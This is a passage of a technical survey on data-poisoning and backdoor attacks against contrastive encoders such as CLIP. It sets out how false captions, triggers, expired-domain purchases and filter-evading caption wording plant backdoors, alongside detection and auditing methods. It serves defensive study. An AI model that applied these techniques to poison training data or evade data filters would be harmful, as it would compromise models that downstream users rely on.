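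Someone who plants web pages has less power than this adversary, because they can add examples but usually cannot inspect the whole dataset and delete the clean examples that matter most. In the malicious-noise model, the adversary can only inject bad examples. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) cites a classical result that a learner aiming for error $\epsilon$ in this model can tolerate a noise share of at most $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. Solving for the error gives a floor of $\eta/(1-\eta)$, which is 1.01 percent for a noise share of 1 percent, about half of Zhao's figure. Zhao's guarantees for large samples carry over to the weaker attacker, but the $2\eta$ floor may not.

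These results concern average error, which limits their use for predicting the effect of targeted poisoning. In a collection of a million images, a random triplet has about a three-in-a-million chance of including a particular photograph, so an attacker could scramble every comparison involving that photograph and barely change the average. The theorems also assume a learner that picks the distance function that disagrees least with its sample, whereas a real encoder follows InfoNCE gradients for a limited number of steps.

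Chuang and colleagues take another guarantee from work on noisy labels, and it applies only to some losses. For two-class problems with certain non-negative "symmetric" losses, training on noisy labels gives an expected loss on clean data of at most $\epsilon/(1-2\eta_{\max})$, where $\epsilon$ is the best achievable clean loss and $\eta_{\max}$ is the highest probability of a wrong label for any single input. InfoNCE is not symmetric, but RINCE is at one end of its range. With $\eta_{\max}=0.01$, the bound is only about 2 percent above $\epsilon$, but the guarantee requires the probability of a wrong label to stay below one half for every input. That probability is 1 for a photograph that occurs in the training data only with false captions, so targeted poisoning can break the condition with a handful of examples.

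## Tracing a changed embedding to a wrong classification

An embedding can move a long way without changing the predicted class, because the prediction changes only when another class gets the highest score. This can happen when the embedding crosses a fixed decision boundary or when the boundary moves past the embedding. The two cases usually affect different numbers of inputs and need different repairs.

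### A moved point and a moved boundary

Suppose all embeddings lie on a circle and a zero-shot classifier has two classes, with class A's text embedding at 0° and class B's at 90°. The boundary is at 45°, so the classifier assigns an image at 80° to B. If poisoning moves this image to 40°, its similarity to A's text rises from 0.17 to 0.77 and its similarity to B's text falls from 0.98 to 0.64. The classifier now assigns it to A, and no other image changes class.

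If the attacker instead moves A's text embedding to 20° and leaves the images unchanged, the boundary moves to 55°, and every image between 45° and 55° changes from B to A. That is 11 percent of the images if they are spread evenly between 0° and 90°. The image at 80° is still classified as B. To change it to A this way, the attacker would have to move A's text embedding past 70°, which would also reassign everything between 45° and 80°, or 39 percent of all images.

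The same distinction holds in any number of dimensions. Write $d=w_A-w_B$ for the difference between the two text embeddings, so that an image $x$ goes to A when $f(x)^\top d$ is positive. If training changes the image's embedding by $\Delta f(x)$ and the difference by $\Delta d$, the score changes by

$$\Delta f(x)^\top d+f(x)^\top\Delta d+\Delta f(x)^\top\Delta d$$

The term $\Delta f(x)^\top d$ depends on how far this image's embedding has moved along $d$. The change $\Delta d$ enters the score of every image.

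The circle exaggerates the side effects of moving a boundary, because in thousands of dimensions a boundary can turn a long way in directions in which ordinary images hardly differ. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, using a linear classifier for dogs and fish on top of a frozen supervised network. They added one poisoned image to about 1,800 clean ones. It looked like a dog and was labeled "dog", but its embedding lay next to that of a chosen fish photograph. Fitting the poisoned image turned the boundary by 23 degrees on average, which put the fish photograph on the dog side. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, which included both dogs and fish as the chosen image, while test accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percent from 99.5 percent. The classifier had more adjustable weights than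 training examples, so it could fit the poisoned image and still fit all the clean ones. Stable accuracy on clean images therefore doesn't prove that a boundary hasn't moved.

### Why poisoned pre-training mostly moves the point

Shafahi and colleagues also poisoned a network in which every layer could change. This time the boundary turned by only fractions of a degree. Training on 50 poisoned images instead changed the earlier layers, which moved the chosen image's embedding into the target class. The attack was also harder, succeeding about 60 percent of the time for one pair of classes. A single poisoned image failed because the network learned to separate it from the chosen image.

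Contrastive pre-training also changes every layer, and honest captions usually hold the class texts in place. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, tested where the change ends up by swapping encoders between a clean and a backdoored CLIP model. For their reproduction of Carlini and Terzis's backdoor, the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 were:

| Image encoder | Text encoder | Attack success rate |
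|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 9.9% |
| Poisoned | Clean | 99.99% |
| Clean | Poisoned | 9.9% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 100% |

A rate of 9.9 percent is chance level here. The attack needs only the poisoned image encoder, and adding the poisoned text encoder has almost no further effect, so in this model the attack moved the embeddings of triggered images without moving the boundary. The models started from OpenAI's trained weights, which may have helped keep the embeddings of the class texts in place. A model trained from scratch on poisoned data could show a different mix of image embedding and boundary shifts.

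Clean accuracy stays about the same in such a case because an ordinary test set contains no images with the trigger and at most one image whose embedding a targeted attack has shifted.

Some attacks on CLIP do move the boundary. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines prompt tuning, in which a builder freezes both encoders and trains a small network to adjust the class texts. In the version it examines, the adjustment depends on the image, so each image has its own boundary. A backdoor in this small network can realign the texts when the trigger is present and leave image embeddings largely unaffected. The backdoor moves the boundary only for triggered images, so clean accuracy can again stay level. Xiang and colleagues found that the success of one attack on learned prompts dropped to chance if either the poisoned prompt or the trigger was missing. The same attack also worked against classifiers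 that used only image features, so attacks on prompts can also move image embeddings.

### Why averaging cannot explain the effect

It is tempting to picture poison as an impurity that drags a class towards itself in proportion to its amount. Suppose a classifier represents class A by the mean $\mu$ of its examples' embeddings, and a share $\epsilon$ of those examples is poison with embedding $p$. The contaminated mean is

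$$(1-\epsilon)\mu+\epsilon p=\mu+\epsilon(p-\mu)$$

If 1 percent of a class is poison, the class mean moves 1 percent of the way toward it. On the circle, with the genuine examples of A at 0° and the poison at 80°, the mean turns by 0.57° and the boundary with B moves from 45° to about 45.3°. Poison would have to make up 84 percent of the class to move the boundary to 80°.

Real attacks need far less poisoned data, because the encoder learns a new association instead of averaging. When Carlini and Terzis poisoned 0.01 percent of a dataset with a backdoor, the embeddings of pairs of images with the trigger had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary images. The encoder had learned to respond to the trigger, which moved the embeddings of otherwise unrelated photographs closer together than averaging over the dataset could have.

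A model of supervised learning shows how fitting differs from averaging. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses kernel ridge regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples and serves as a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. Suppose $m$ of $n$ training examples are near-copies of one another in the model's feature space and all carry the same wrong label $y_t$. If they dominate the change at a triggered input $x_0$, its predicted score shifts by

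$$\Delta s(x_0)=k_0\,y_t\,\frac{m}{n\lambda+k_p m}$$

Here $k_0$ is the similarity between $x_0$ and the poison, $k_p$ is the poison's similarity to itself, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method penalises complicated fits. If both similarities are 1 and the poisoning rate is 1 percent, the shift is $0.01/0.011$, or 91 percent of $y_t$, at $\lambda=0.001$, but only 9 percent at $\lambda=0.1$. A flexible model can thus fit a small group of poisoned examples almost completely, while the shift stays small for an input unlike the poison, where $k_0$ is near zero.

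The formula depends on the poison and the triggered inputs being close together in feature space. Granziol checked this with a supervised network on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1 percent. For the nine non-target classes, the mean embedding of clean images was 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class's mean. Adding the trigger reduced the distance to between 1.1 and 1.8 units and also brought the embeddings closer to one another. Granziol did not work out how much the remaining spread affects the theory.

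Labels help to produce this collapse because, late in supervised training, the embeddings of examples with the same label tend to gather around one point. A mislabelled image with a trigger therefore moves towards the target class with the other examples that have that label. Contrastive training does not group examples by label in this way, so the supervised result shows what a strong association looks like but cannot be used to estimate how often contrastive poisoning will create one.

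### What a linear probe inherits

Fitting a linear probe on clean labels does not necessarily correct the encoder's mistakes, because the probe is trained only on the embeddings that the encoder produces. If none of the labelled images contains the trigger, no training example penalises a boundary that puts triggered images in the target class. If the encoder places triggered images among genuine members of that class, a probe that classifies the genuine members correctly will also assign the triggered images to the class.

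Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, tested this with CorruptEncoder, the image-only attack discussed earlier that weakens during training. They pre-trained encoders with MoCo-v2 on 100 ImageNet classes, with 650 poisoned images making up 0.5 percent of the data, then fitted linear classifiers on four labelled datasets: the same 100 classes (A), another 100 ImageNet classes (B), pets and flowers.

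| Labelled dataset | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, poisoned encoder | Attack success rate, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset A | 69.3% | 69.6% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet subset B | 60.8% | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| Pets | 55.8% | 56.9% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | 70.8% | 69.7% | 89.0% |

With a clean encoder, the trigger caused at most 1.5 percent of images to be classified as the target class. The poisoned encoders gave slightly higher clean accuracy on three of the four datasets, so someone choosing an encoder by accuracy could easily have picked a poisoned one.

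CorruptEncoder can still fail because it links the trigger to a few reference photographs of the target class, and this link can move the photographs' embeddings as well as those of the triggered images. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reference photograph can move away from the centre of its own class, and the probe may then put both the photograph and the triggered images in another class. When they used part of the same poison budget to tie the reference photographs to other images of the target class, the attack's success rate on subset B rose from 89.9 to 97.8 percent. The attack therefore needs the triggered images to embed close to a reference photograph and the photograph to stay on the target class's side of the probe's boundary.

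### When the zero-shot classifier and the probe disagree

Carlini and Terzis tested both zero-shot classifiers and probes on their poisoned CLIP models, fitting the probes on 50,000 random ImageNet images. With targeted poisoning, the zero-shot classifier was vulnerable whenever the probe was, and vice versa. With backdoors, however, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable when the probe was not. They left explaining this difference to future work.

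The wording of the captions is an unlikely cause. An attacker who copies the zero-shot classifier's phrases into the captions might fool only that classifier. But in their backdoor experiments, Carlini and Terzis took the captions from the training set and did not assume that the attacker knew those phrases.

A more plausible explanation is that the two classifiers use different information. The zero-shot classifier measures how close an image is to a class's text, and the poison pulls triggered images towards captions about the target class. The probe learns from genuine photographs, so it can use visual details that the class text does not reflect.

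A three-dimensional example shows how a trigger could change a zero-shot classifier's prediction without changing a linear probe's. Let the text embeddings of A and B be $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Genuine images of A lie at $(0.6,0,0.8)$ and those of B at $(0,0.6,-0.8)$, so the last coordinate separates the images but does not affect their zero-shot scores. Suppose a trigger moves an image of B to $(0.6,0,-0.8)$. The zero-shot classifier scores it 0.6 for A and 0 for B, so it wrongly predicts A. A linear probe with its boundary midway between the genuine images uses the difference between their embeddings, $(0.6,-0.6,1.6)$, as its weights. It gives the triggered image a score of $0.36-1.28=-0.92$, and because negative scores fall on B's side of the boundary, it correctly predicts B.

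This hypothesis would also fit the agreement on targeted poisoning, because an encoder can memorise one photograph and move its whole embedding, visual details included. A backdoor has to work on new photographs, whose own content interferes with the trigger's effect. A test of the hypothesis would compare the two classifiers while measuring how much of the original content remains in the embeddings.

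*Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect support from another attack on CLIP. It plotted the embeddings of triggered images and found them inside the target class's boundary but clearly apart from its genuine images. The paper's defence provides firmer evidence. It froze both encoders and adjusted only the class texts, using clean images and simulated triggers. On ImageNet, the success rate of a simple patch backdoor fell from 96.51 to 0.08 percent, while clean accuracy went from 58.83 to 58.88 percent. A boundary that separates triggered from genuine images therefore existed in that space. But the tuning used simulated triggers, and a probe fitted on clean images alone would find such a boundary only by luck, or because the visual details that identify the target class happen to exclude the triggered images.

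The two kinds of classifier do not always disagree. In the reproduction by Xiang and colleagues, the backdoor succeeded almost every time against both the zero-shot classifier and classifiers trained on frozen image features. *BadEncoder* (2021) also reports high success against both, but that attack alters the encoder's weights directly and can have a stronger effect than planted data. Carlini and Terzis's original backdoor fooled the zero-shot classifier only about half the time. A gap seems more likely when the trigger moves images only part of the way toward the target class, since both classifiers will fail once triggered images sit in the middle of that class. Until the cause is known, an auditor should test every kind of classifier that users will build, and not treat a probe that resists a trigger as evidence that zero-shot use is safe.

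### Poisoned labels on a clean encoder

An attacker can also poison only the labelled images used to fit the probe. The encoder stays frozen, so every clean image keeps its embedding and only the boundary can move. The dog-and-fish experiment was a targeted attack of this kind. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks that try to lower overall accuracy.

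The researchers used two clean encoders, a ResNet-18 that they trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and a larger ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v3 on ImageNet. For each encoder, they fitted a linear classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 training images. Without poison, test accuracy was 89.71 percent with the SimCLR encoder and 93.03 percent with the MoCo encoder. The attacker could add images but not remove any, and each added image kept the label of the clean image it was made from. The attacker also knew the training data, the training procedure and the encoder's weights. Knowing the weights is realistic when the encoder is a public download, but knowing the rest is a strong assumption.

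The most damaging attacks exploit the way training comes to rest. A linear classifier stops changing when the gradients from all its examples cancel. The attacker picks a bad boundary and looks for images whose gradients would cancel those of the clean images there. With 1,500 poisoned images against 50,000 clean ones, the average poisoned gradient has to be about 33 times as large as the average clean one and point the opposite way. The resulting losses, in percentage points of test accuracy, were:

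| Attack with 1,500 added images | SimCLR encoder | MoCo encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cancelling, no limits on the images | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient cancelling, images must stay close to normal ones | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Feature matching, strictest similarity setting | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| The same, after removal of abnormal images | not reported | 7.21 |

The large losses at the top came from images that looked like noise. Their pixel values were about 100 times the normal size with the SimCLR encoder and 290 times with the MoCo encoder. Ordinary image files can't store such values, so a range check would stop this version of the attack. Feature matching first computes which embeddings would cause the damage, then searches for natural-looking images that produce them. With the MoCo encoder, 12 percent of the images from feature matching still had abnormally large values, and removing them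 cut the loss by two thirds.

Finding images that produce the desired poisoned embeddings is difficult. When Lu and colleagues inserted poisoned embeddings directly, accuracy with the SimCLR encoder fell by 36.61 points, but they could not find normal-looking images that had the same effect. A frozen encoder thus restricts the attacker as well as the builder, because poison can shift the decision boundary only through embeddings that some image produces.

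A frozen encoder also weakened an attack that slightly altered every training image, adding a pattern to each class that a network could learn instead of the images' content. Networks trained from scratch on this data lost about 75 points of accuracy, while linear classifiers on the frozen encoders lost 7.55 and 7.88 points. This is probably because a linear classifier can use only the features the encoder already computes, and an encoder trained on clean data has not learned to detect the added pattern.

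Lu and colleagues suggest that the MoCo encoder did worse because it was trained on different images from those it had to classify. Their two set-ups also differ in architecture, embedding size and training method, so the comparison does not isolate that cause. Most people who use these encoders take the encoder from one source and a small labelled set from another, and they still have reason to check the labelled set carefully.

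When a linear classifier mislabels images, an auditor can help locate the fault by refitting it on labelled images from a trusted source. Refitting doesn't change the encoder's embeddings, so if the errors disappear, the old labelled data probably caused them, and replacing the classifier is enough. If a trigger or a particular photograph still produces the same wrong class, the encoder is the most likely cause. For a zero-shot classifier, the equivalent check is to replace the image or text encoder with a clean one from a model with the same embedding space.

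## Inspecting image–text training data

If swapping in a clean encoder removes an error, the next step is to inspect the suspect encoder's training data. For a CLIP-style model, this data consists of images paired with captions. The basic attack pairs an image with a caption that describes something else.

### Why a false caption works like a false label

A supervised classifier has a weight vector for each class, and training on an image labelled "dog" pulls the image's embedding towards the "dog" vector. CLIP has no class vectors during training, but a zero-shot classifier built from it later uses the embeddings of class texts as its class vectors. Captions about dogs tend to have embeddings near that of the "dog" class text, so training CLIP to match a photograph of a cat with dog captions moves the photograph's embedding towards the vector that will later define "dog".

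A caption is less precise than a label because it also mentions other things. Write the embedding of caption $i$ as $a\,w+b\,n_i$, where $w$ is the class direction, $n_i$ is everything else in the caption, and $a^2+b^2=1$. With $a=0.6$, an image that moved all the way to one caption would have a similarity of 0.6 with the class direction. If $n$ captions pull on the same image and the rest of their content is unrelated, those other parts partly cancel. The combined pull then has this similarity with $w$:

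$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2/n}}$$

The value is 0.79 for three captions and 0.92 for ten. Several different captions about one class therefore approximate a label better together than any one of them does alone.

### Which embedding moves

Carlini and Terzis point out that a model can fit an image–caption pair by moving the image's embedding, the caption's embedding or both. An attacker who wants the image misclassified needs the image's embedding to move. If only the caption's embedding moves, the loss falls just as well but the image may keep its correct class, a problem the attacker doesn't have with false labels.

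Their answer is to pair the image with varied captions, because changing one image embedding is simpler than changing the embedding of every caption. A rough model shows why. Suppose each unsatisfied pair pulls on both of its members with force $r$, and the honest training data hold each embedding in place like a spring, with stiffness $k_x$ for the image and $k_t$ for each caption. The image feels $n$ pulls and each caption feels one, so the image's displacement $u$ and a caption's displacement $v$ satisfy

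$$n\,r=k_x u,\qquad r=k_t v,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{u}{v}=n\,\frac{k_t}{k_x}$$

If a single caption appeared $n$ times instead, it would also receive $n$ pulls, and the factor $n$ would disappear. The ratio $k_t/k_x$ also favours the attacker when the captions use common words and the photograph is rare.

Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, tested how much the image and text encoders each contribute to a poisoning attack. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on poisoned data so that searches for one class of object would return pictures of another, the target class, and froze one encoder or both. The table gives the average rank of the first target-class picture in the search results on two sets of captioned photographs, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

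| Encoder free to change | Flickr-PASCAL | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47.9 | 126.7 |
| Text only | 3.5 | 23.2 |
| Image only | 3.0 | 17.6 |
| Both | 2.2 | 15.3 |

Either encoder could learn most of the false association alone. When both could change, the image embeddings ended up farther from those of a clean model than the text embeddings did. This agrees with the encoder swaps by Xiang and colleagues, where the poisoned image encoder accounted for the whole backdoor. An auditor still can't assume that the text encoder is unaffected, especially in a search engine, where it processes users' queries.

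### The founding experiment

Carlini and Terzis were the first to show that a few false captions are enough to poison CLIP. They trained it from scratch with a ResNet-50 image encoder on two sets of captioned web images, the 3-million-pair Conceptual Captions and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC. For targeted poisoning, they picked a random photograph from outside the training set and a random wrong class from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then added between 1 and 512 copies of the photograph with captions about that class. For backdoors, they used many different images with a trigger.

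| Attack | Poisoned pairs | Training pairs | Success with a zero-shot classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen image | 3 | 3 million | 40% |
| One chosen image | 15 | 15 million | 20% |
| Backdoor | 300 | 3 million | about 50% |

As mentioned earlier, clean accuracy gave no warning of any of these attacks.

The exact percentages are less certain than the effect. With 32 models as independent trials, a measured rate of 40 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 26 to 58 percent. The two attacks on a chosen image both poison 0.0001 percent of the data, but the datasets differ in content as well as size, so these two results alone aren't enough to determine how an attack scales. More trials would have required a lot of computation. Training one model took roughly 100 GPU-hours on Conceptual Captions and 600 on YFCC, and testing backdoors at three poisoning rates took about 10,000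 GPU-hours because each backdoor needed its own model.

Three false pairs also have more influence than their number suggests, because training ran for 30 epochs and the model trained on each one 30 times. Carlini and Terzis attribute the attack's success to overfitting, because networks memorise training examples and contrastive models show a larger gap between training and test performance than supervised ones.

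### Attacks on whole classes and through text

An attacker can also redirect a whole class of ordinary inputs without a trigger. Yang and colleagues added 125 pairs of sheep captions and aeroplane pictures to the fine-tuning data, making up 0.08 percent of it. They then used new captions about sheep to search a test set of new pictures. An aeroplane appeared in the top ten results for 94 percent of the searches, compared with 20 percent in the baseline. On COCO, pairing boat captions with dog pictures in 0.24 percent of the data raised the figure from 12 to 52 percent. Ordinary searches worked about as well as before, and slightly better on COCO.

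They then tried every combination of the 20 classes in Flickr-PASCAL. Most of the attacks worked, but redirecting a class to "person" was harder. Many pictures labelled as chairs or screens also contain people, so the clean data held far more pairs with people than the labels showed. Poison aimed at a rare subject has less clean data to counteract it, so a reviewer with limited time has reason to start with rare classes.

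These results come from fine-tuning a pre-trained model. Fine-tuning is easier to poison than pre-training in one respect, because the dataset is small enough that a modest number of pairs makes up a noticeable share of it. Someone who adapts CLIP to a specialist collection should inspect that collection even if the original encoder comes from a trusted source.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, attacked pre-training through the wording of captions. Real captions about the target class often describe a setting unrelated to the class, which weakens the false association. The researchers selected and generated captions whose other content fits the class better, which corresponds to a larger $a$ in the formula above. On a million Conceptual Captions pairs, the model misclassified 23 of the 24 chosen photographs as intended (95.8 percent), compared with 15 (62.5 percent) when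 the attack used ordinary false captions.

The same work put triggers in text. The model learned to link a particular phrase to one class of pictures, so adding the phrase to an unrelated search brought that class to the top. With a sentence as the trigger, this worked for 98.7 percent of searches on Conceptual Captions and 79.1 percent on YFCC, compared with 0.4 percent in a clean model. Yao and colleagues point out that text triggers last better than visual ones because websites recompress and crop pictures but usually copy text unchanged. A zero-shot classifier with fixed class texts won't reveal such a backdoor unless one of those texts contains the phrase, so tests of a search engine need varied queries as well as varied images.

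### A medical case

MedCLIP, a model for chest X-rays, pairs images with any texts that have the same diagnostic label, not just their own reports. This lets it learn from collections that hold only images or only text, but it also means that one false label can affect many pairs. *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (Jin, Huang et al., 2024) examines what happens when some of those labels are wrong.

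For each image, MedCLIP spreads its training target over all the texts in the batch, with weights

$$y_{ij}=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}}}$$

where $S_{ij}$ measures how well the label of image $i$ matches the label of text $j$. Take a batch of 32 texts, half of them "healthy" and half "diseased", with $S$ equal to 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The 16 matching texts then receive 73 percent of the weight. If someone flips the label of a diseased patient's X-ray, 73 percent of its target moves to the 16 "healthy" texts. In ordinary CLIP training, a false caption would tie the same X-ray to a single text.

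Jin and colleagues report 99 percent attack success with only 0.05 percent of the data misaligned, but their attacker also fine-tunes the model with a malicious loss and then releases it. The figure therefore does not estimate the effect of planted data alone. The multiplication of label errors does apply to pure data poisoning, and it can occur without an attacker because, as Jin and colleagues note, medical labels are often noisy.

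### What a reviewer can see

The most direct sign of a false caption is a mismatch with its image. A reviewer can look for mismatches by scoring each image–caption pair with a trusted CLIP model and sorting the pairs by similarity. When Yang and colleagues did this with a model other than the one under attack, clean pairs centred on a similarity of about 0.25 and poisoned pairs on about 0.15.

The gap is real but hard to use at scale. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested such a score in *TraceGuard*, their paper on a method for filtering image–text data. For targeted poisoning with false captions, the score flagged every poisoned pair and 4.8 percent of the clean ones. At the same rates, a set of three million pairs with three poisoned ones would leave the reviewer about 145,000 clean pairs to read, or some 48,000 for every poisoned one, which is too many to check by hand. The score can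 rank pairs, but the reviewer needs other evidence to shorten the list.

Repetition provides some of that evidence, because targeted poisoning usually leaves several copies of one photograph with different captions that share a subject. To find them, a reviewer can group near-identical images and read their captions side by side. Three captions about basketball under the same picture of a cat are much more suspicious than one. Clean data also contain groups of repeated images, because shops and news sites reuse stock photographs under different headlines, so the reviewer has to check whether the captions share a subject that the picture doesn't show.

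Many pipelines delete exact duplicates, but this is not a security measure. Exact matching compares files or strings, so it misses copies that differ by a change too small to notice. Carlini and Terzis report that such changes to images or captions get past duplicate removal without weakening the attack. Removal could even help the attacker by deleting identical, correctly captioned copies of the target photograph, which would have kept its embedding from shifting, while leaving the slightly altered poisoned copies. Comparing embeddings instead of files catches more near-copies, although Carlini and Terzis expect a determined attacker to get around that too.

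A backdoor uses many different photographs, so grouping copies won't reveal it. The reviewer has to look for a detail that recurs across otherwise unrelated pictures whose captions name the same class. Watermarks, logos and camera frames also recur for innocent reasons. The problem is worse in medicine. Jin and colleagues show untampered endoscopy images and chest X-rays that contain patches resembling artificial triggers. A recurring mark is suspicious when it accompanies captions that name one subject and the pictures do not show that subject.

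Comparing a pair with its neighbours can reveal a mismatch that is hard to judge from the pair alone. Take the $k$ images most similar to image $i$ and ask how similar their captions are to caption $i$:

$$S_{x\to y}(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)} e_y(y_i)^\top e_y(y_j)$$

Here $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of neighbouring images, $y_i$ is the caption of image $i$, and $e_y$ is a trusted text encoder. If ten cat photographs have captions about cats and an eleventh has a caption about a bus, the eleventh gets a low score. Li and colleagues use this measure in both directions, along with a count of recurring phrases and several related comparisons.

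### Which poison looks ordinary

Reading captions without their images misses a lot of poisoned data. Yao and colleagues' poisoned captions had a perplexity of 409, compared with 755 for the original web captions. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so the poisoned captions read more smoothly than the originals. A filter that removes clumsy or ungrammatical captions would favour the poisoned ones.

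The same captions stand out, though, when compared with their images. The table below shows how many pairs an image–text similarity score flagged in the TraceGuard tests by Li and colleagues. The left column lists published attacks on CLIP.

| Attack | Poisoned pairs flagged | Clean pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning with false captions | 100% | 4.8% |
| Backdoor with a visible patch | 97.4% | 4.6% |
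| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 4.1% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 4.9% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| C² Attack | 1.1% | 5.1% |

For the last of these, the score flags a smaller share of the poison than of the clean data. A mismatch score cannot detect a poisoned pair whose caption plausibly describes its image. The harm comes from something many such pairs share, so a reviewer who judges one pair at a time has no reason to reject any of them.

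Other signs catch some of the poisoned pairs that similarity misses. Counting recurring phrases found all of the Text-Guided Backdoor's pairs at a setting that flagged 5 percent of clean data. No single sign worked for every attack, and the best one for BadCLIP, an earlier relative of BadCLIP++, found only 28 percent of the poisoned pairs. Repetition also has to be frequent enough to detect. TraceGuard missed the BadCLIP++ poison at all four poisoning rates below 5 percent that Li and colleagues tried, and three poisoned pairs in three million is a rate 50,000 times lower than 5 percent.

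Inspection can flag clean data and miss poisoned data, which limits what a reviewer can conclude from the results. On unpoisoned data, TraceGuard marked 5 to 10 percent of each single-source collection for removal, and 20 percent of a collection that mixed sources. When Li and colleagues removed only the ToxicTextCLIP pairs that their method had detected, the attack still succeeded 79 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent after they removed every poisoned pair.

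Published detection rates may also be too high. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) describes the standard set-up in backdoor research, in which the attacker inserts the target class's name into a few sentence templates. This repetition leaves a trace that a more careful attacker could avoid. Avoiding detection can weaken the attack, however. When Li and colleagues let an attacker adapt both images and wording to TraceGuard, detection of BadCLIP++ fell to 1 percent, but the attack's success on unfiltered data fell from 87 to 8 percent. Rewording worked better for the Text-Guided Backdoor, where detection dropped to 13 percent and success after filtering rose from about 2 to 16 percent.

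### How outsiders get data into web-scale sets

All of this assumes that an attacker can get examples into the training set. Jin and colleagues thought this would be difficult with the large, varied collections that major developers use. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues had already found, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), that adding examples to public datasets was cheap.

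LAION-400M, an open dataset of about 400 million captioned images, and others like it list captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. When the domain behind an address expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different image under the old caption. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar dataset. Older datasets are more exposed, but even on the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1 percent of its images were hosted on domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

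Researchers bought some of the expired domains to see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. They served no images and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

This attacker can change pictures but not captions, which is less freedom than Carlini and Terzis assumed. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for captions that already named the target class and replaced the images in their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the set, changed how the model classified a chosen image in 60 percent of cases. This figure is rough because they trained only one model and used ten target classes. Since the attack leaves every original caption in place, a reviewer could not detect it by checking the published list of captions.

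An image's history can reveal poisoning even when its content does not. Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed owners and whose images had changed since the dataset's release. They found one in Conceptual Captions, owned by a domain reseller that answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, more than 175 million images had changed in some way, but they found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains. They found no sign that anyone had used the attack.

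A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint that changes if any byte of a file changes, so a downloader can use it to reject any picture that differs from the one the maintainer saw. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions. Checking hashes discards a lot of data, however. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes, because websites resize and recompress pictures. Looser fingerprints that tolerate such changes would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a picture to match them. Hashes also can't detect poison that was already on the page when the maintainer first visited it.

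### Whether the weakness persists in 2026

Recent work treats the problem as unsolved. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes poisoning public data as a more realistic attack than tampering with training, because nobody can thoroughly clean large, loosely labelled collections. In the TraceGuard experiments, the BadCLIP++ attack succeeded 91 percent of the time on a model trained without filtering.

That laboratory result does not show that any CLIP model in public use contains planted data. The search for real cases covered two datasets, using LAION-400M downloads from 2022, and the domain prices are from 2023. Both may be out of date for a given collection. Anyone training on a list of web addresses today can repeat the ownership check on that list, starting with the domains that host the most images.

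## Inspecting unlabelled image data

An image-only training set has no captions, so a reviewer cannot look for text that contradicts a picture. Training without labels does not inherently resist backdoors, although early attacks on such data worked so poorly that Li and colleagues, who developed CTRL, asked whether it did. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) reaches the same conclusion after reviewing the later attacks. How well each attack works is much less clear, because research teams have measured very different success rates for the same attack.

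### Planting an association without a label

In image-only training, the two random crops that form a positive pair usually show the same thing. But if a picture has a dog on the left and a cat on the right, one crop may contain only the dog and the other only the cat. Training then pulls the dog and cat embeddings together, much as CLIP training would if a cat photo had a caption about dogs.

How often this happens depends on the size of the crops. Suppose each animal fills half of the picture, and each crop is a full-height strip that covers a share $s$ of the width and lands at a random position. For $s$ below one half, the probability that a crop shows only the dog is

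$$q=\frac{0.5-s}{1-s}$$

and the probability for the cat is the same. Two independent crops then divide the animals between them with probability $2q^2$. That is 28 percent for crops covering a fifth of the width, 6 percent for two fifths, and zero from one half upwards. Training draws new crops in every epoch, so the chances add up. If the average over all crop sizes were 10 percent, 500 such pictures would supply about 15,000 false pairs in 300 epochs.

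Images that combine two unrelated subjects also occur online without any attacker, as Liu and colleagues found with an ordinary image search. Their effects are scattered because each image links a different pair of subjects, whereas poisoned composites all link the same pair.

An attacker can also add one pattern to many pictures of the target class. This links the pattern to the class, as described earlier, if the pattern is still present after cropping and colour changes. A pattern that covers the whole picture appears in every crop, but a small patch may fall outside one.

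### What successive attacks added

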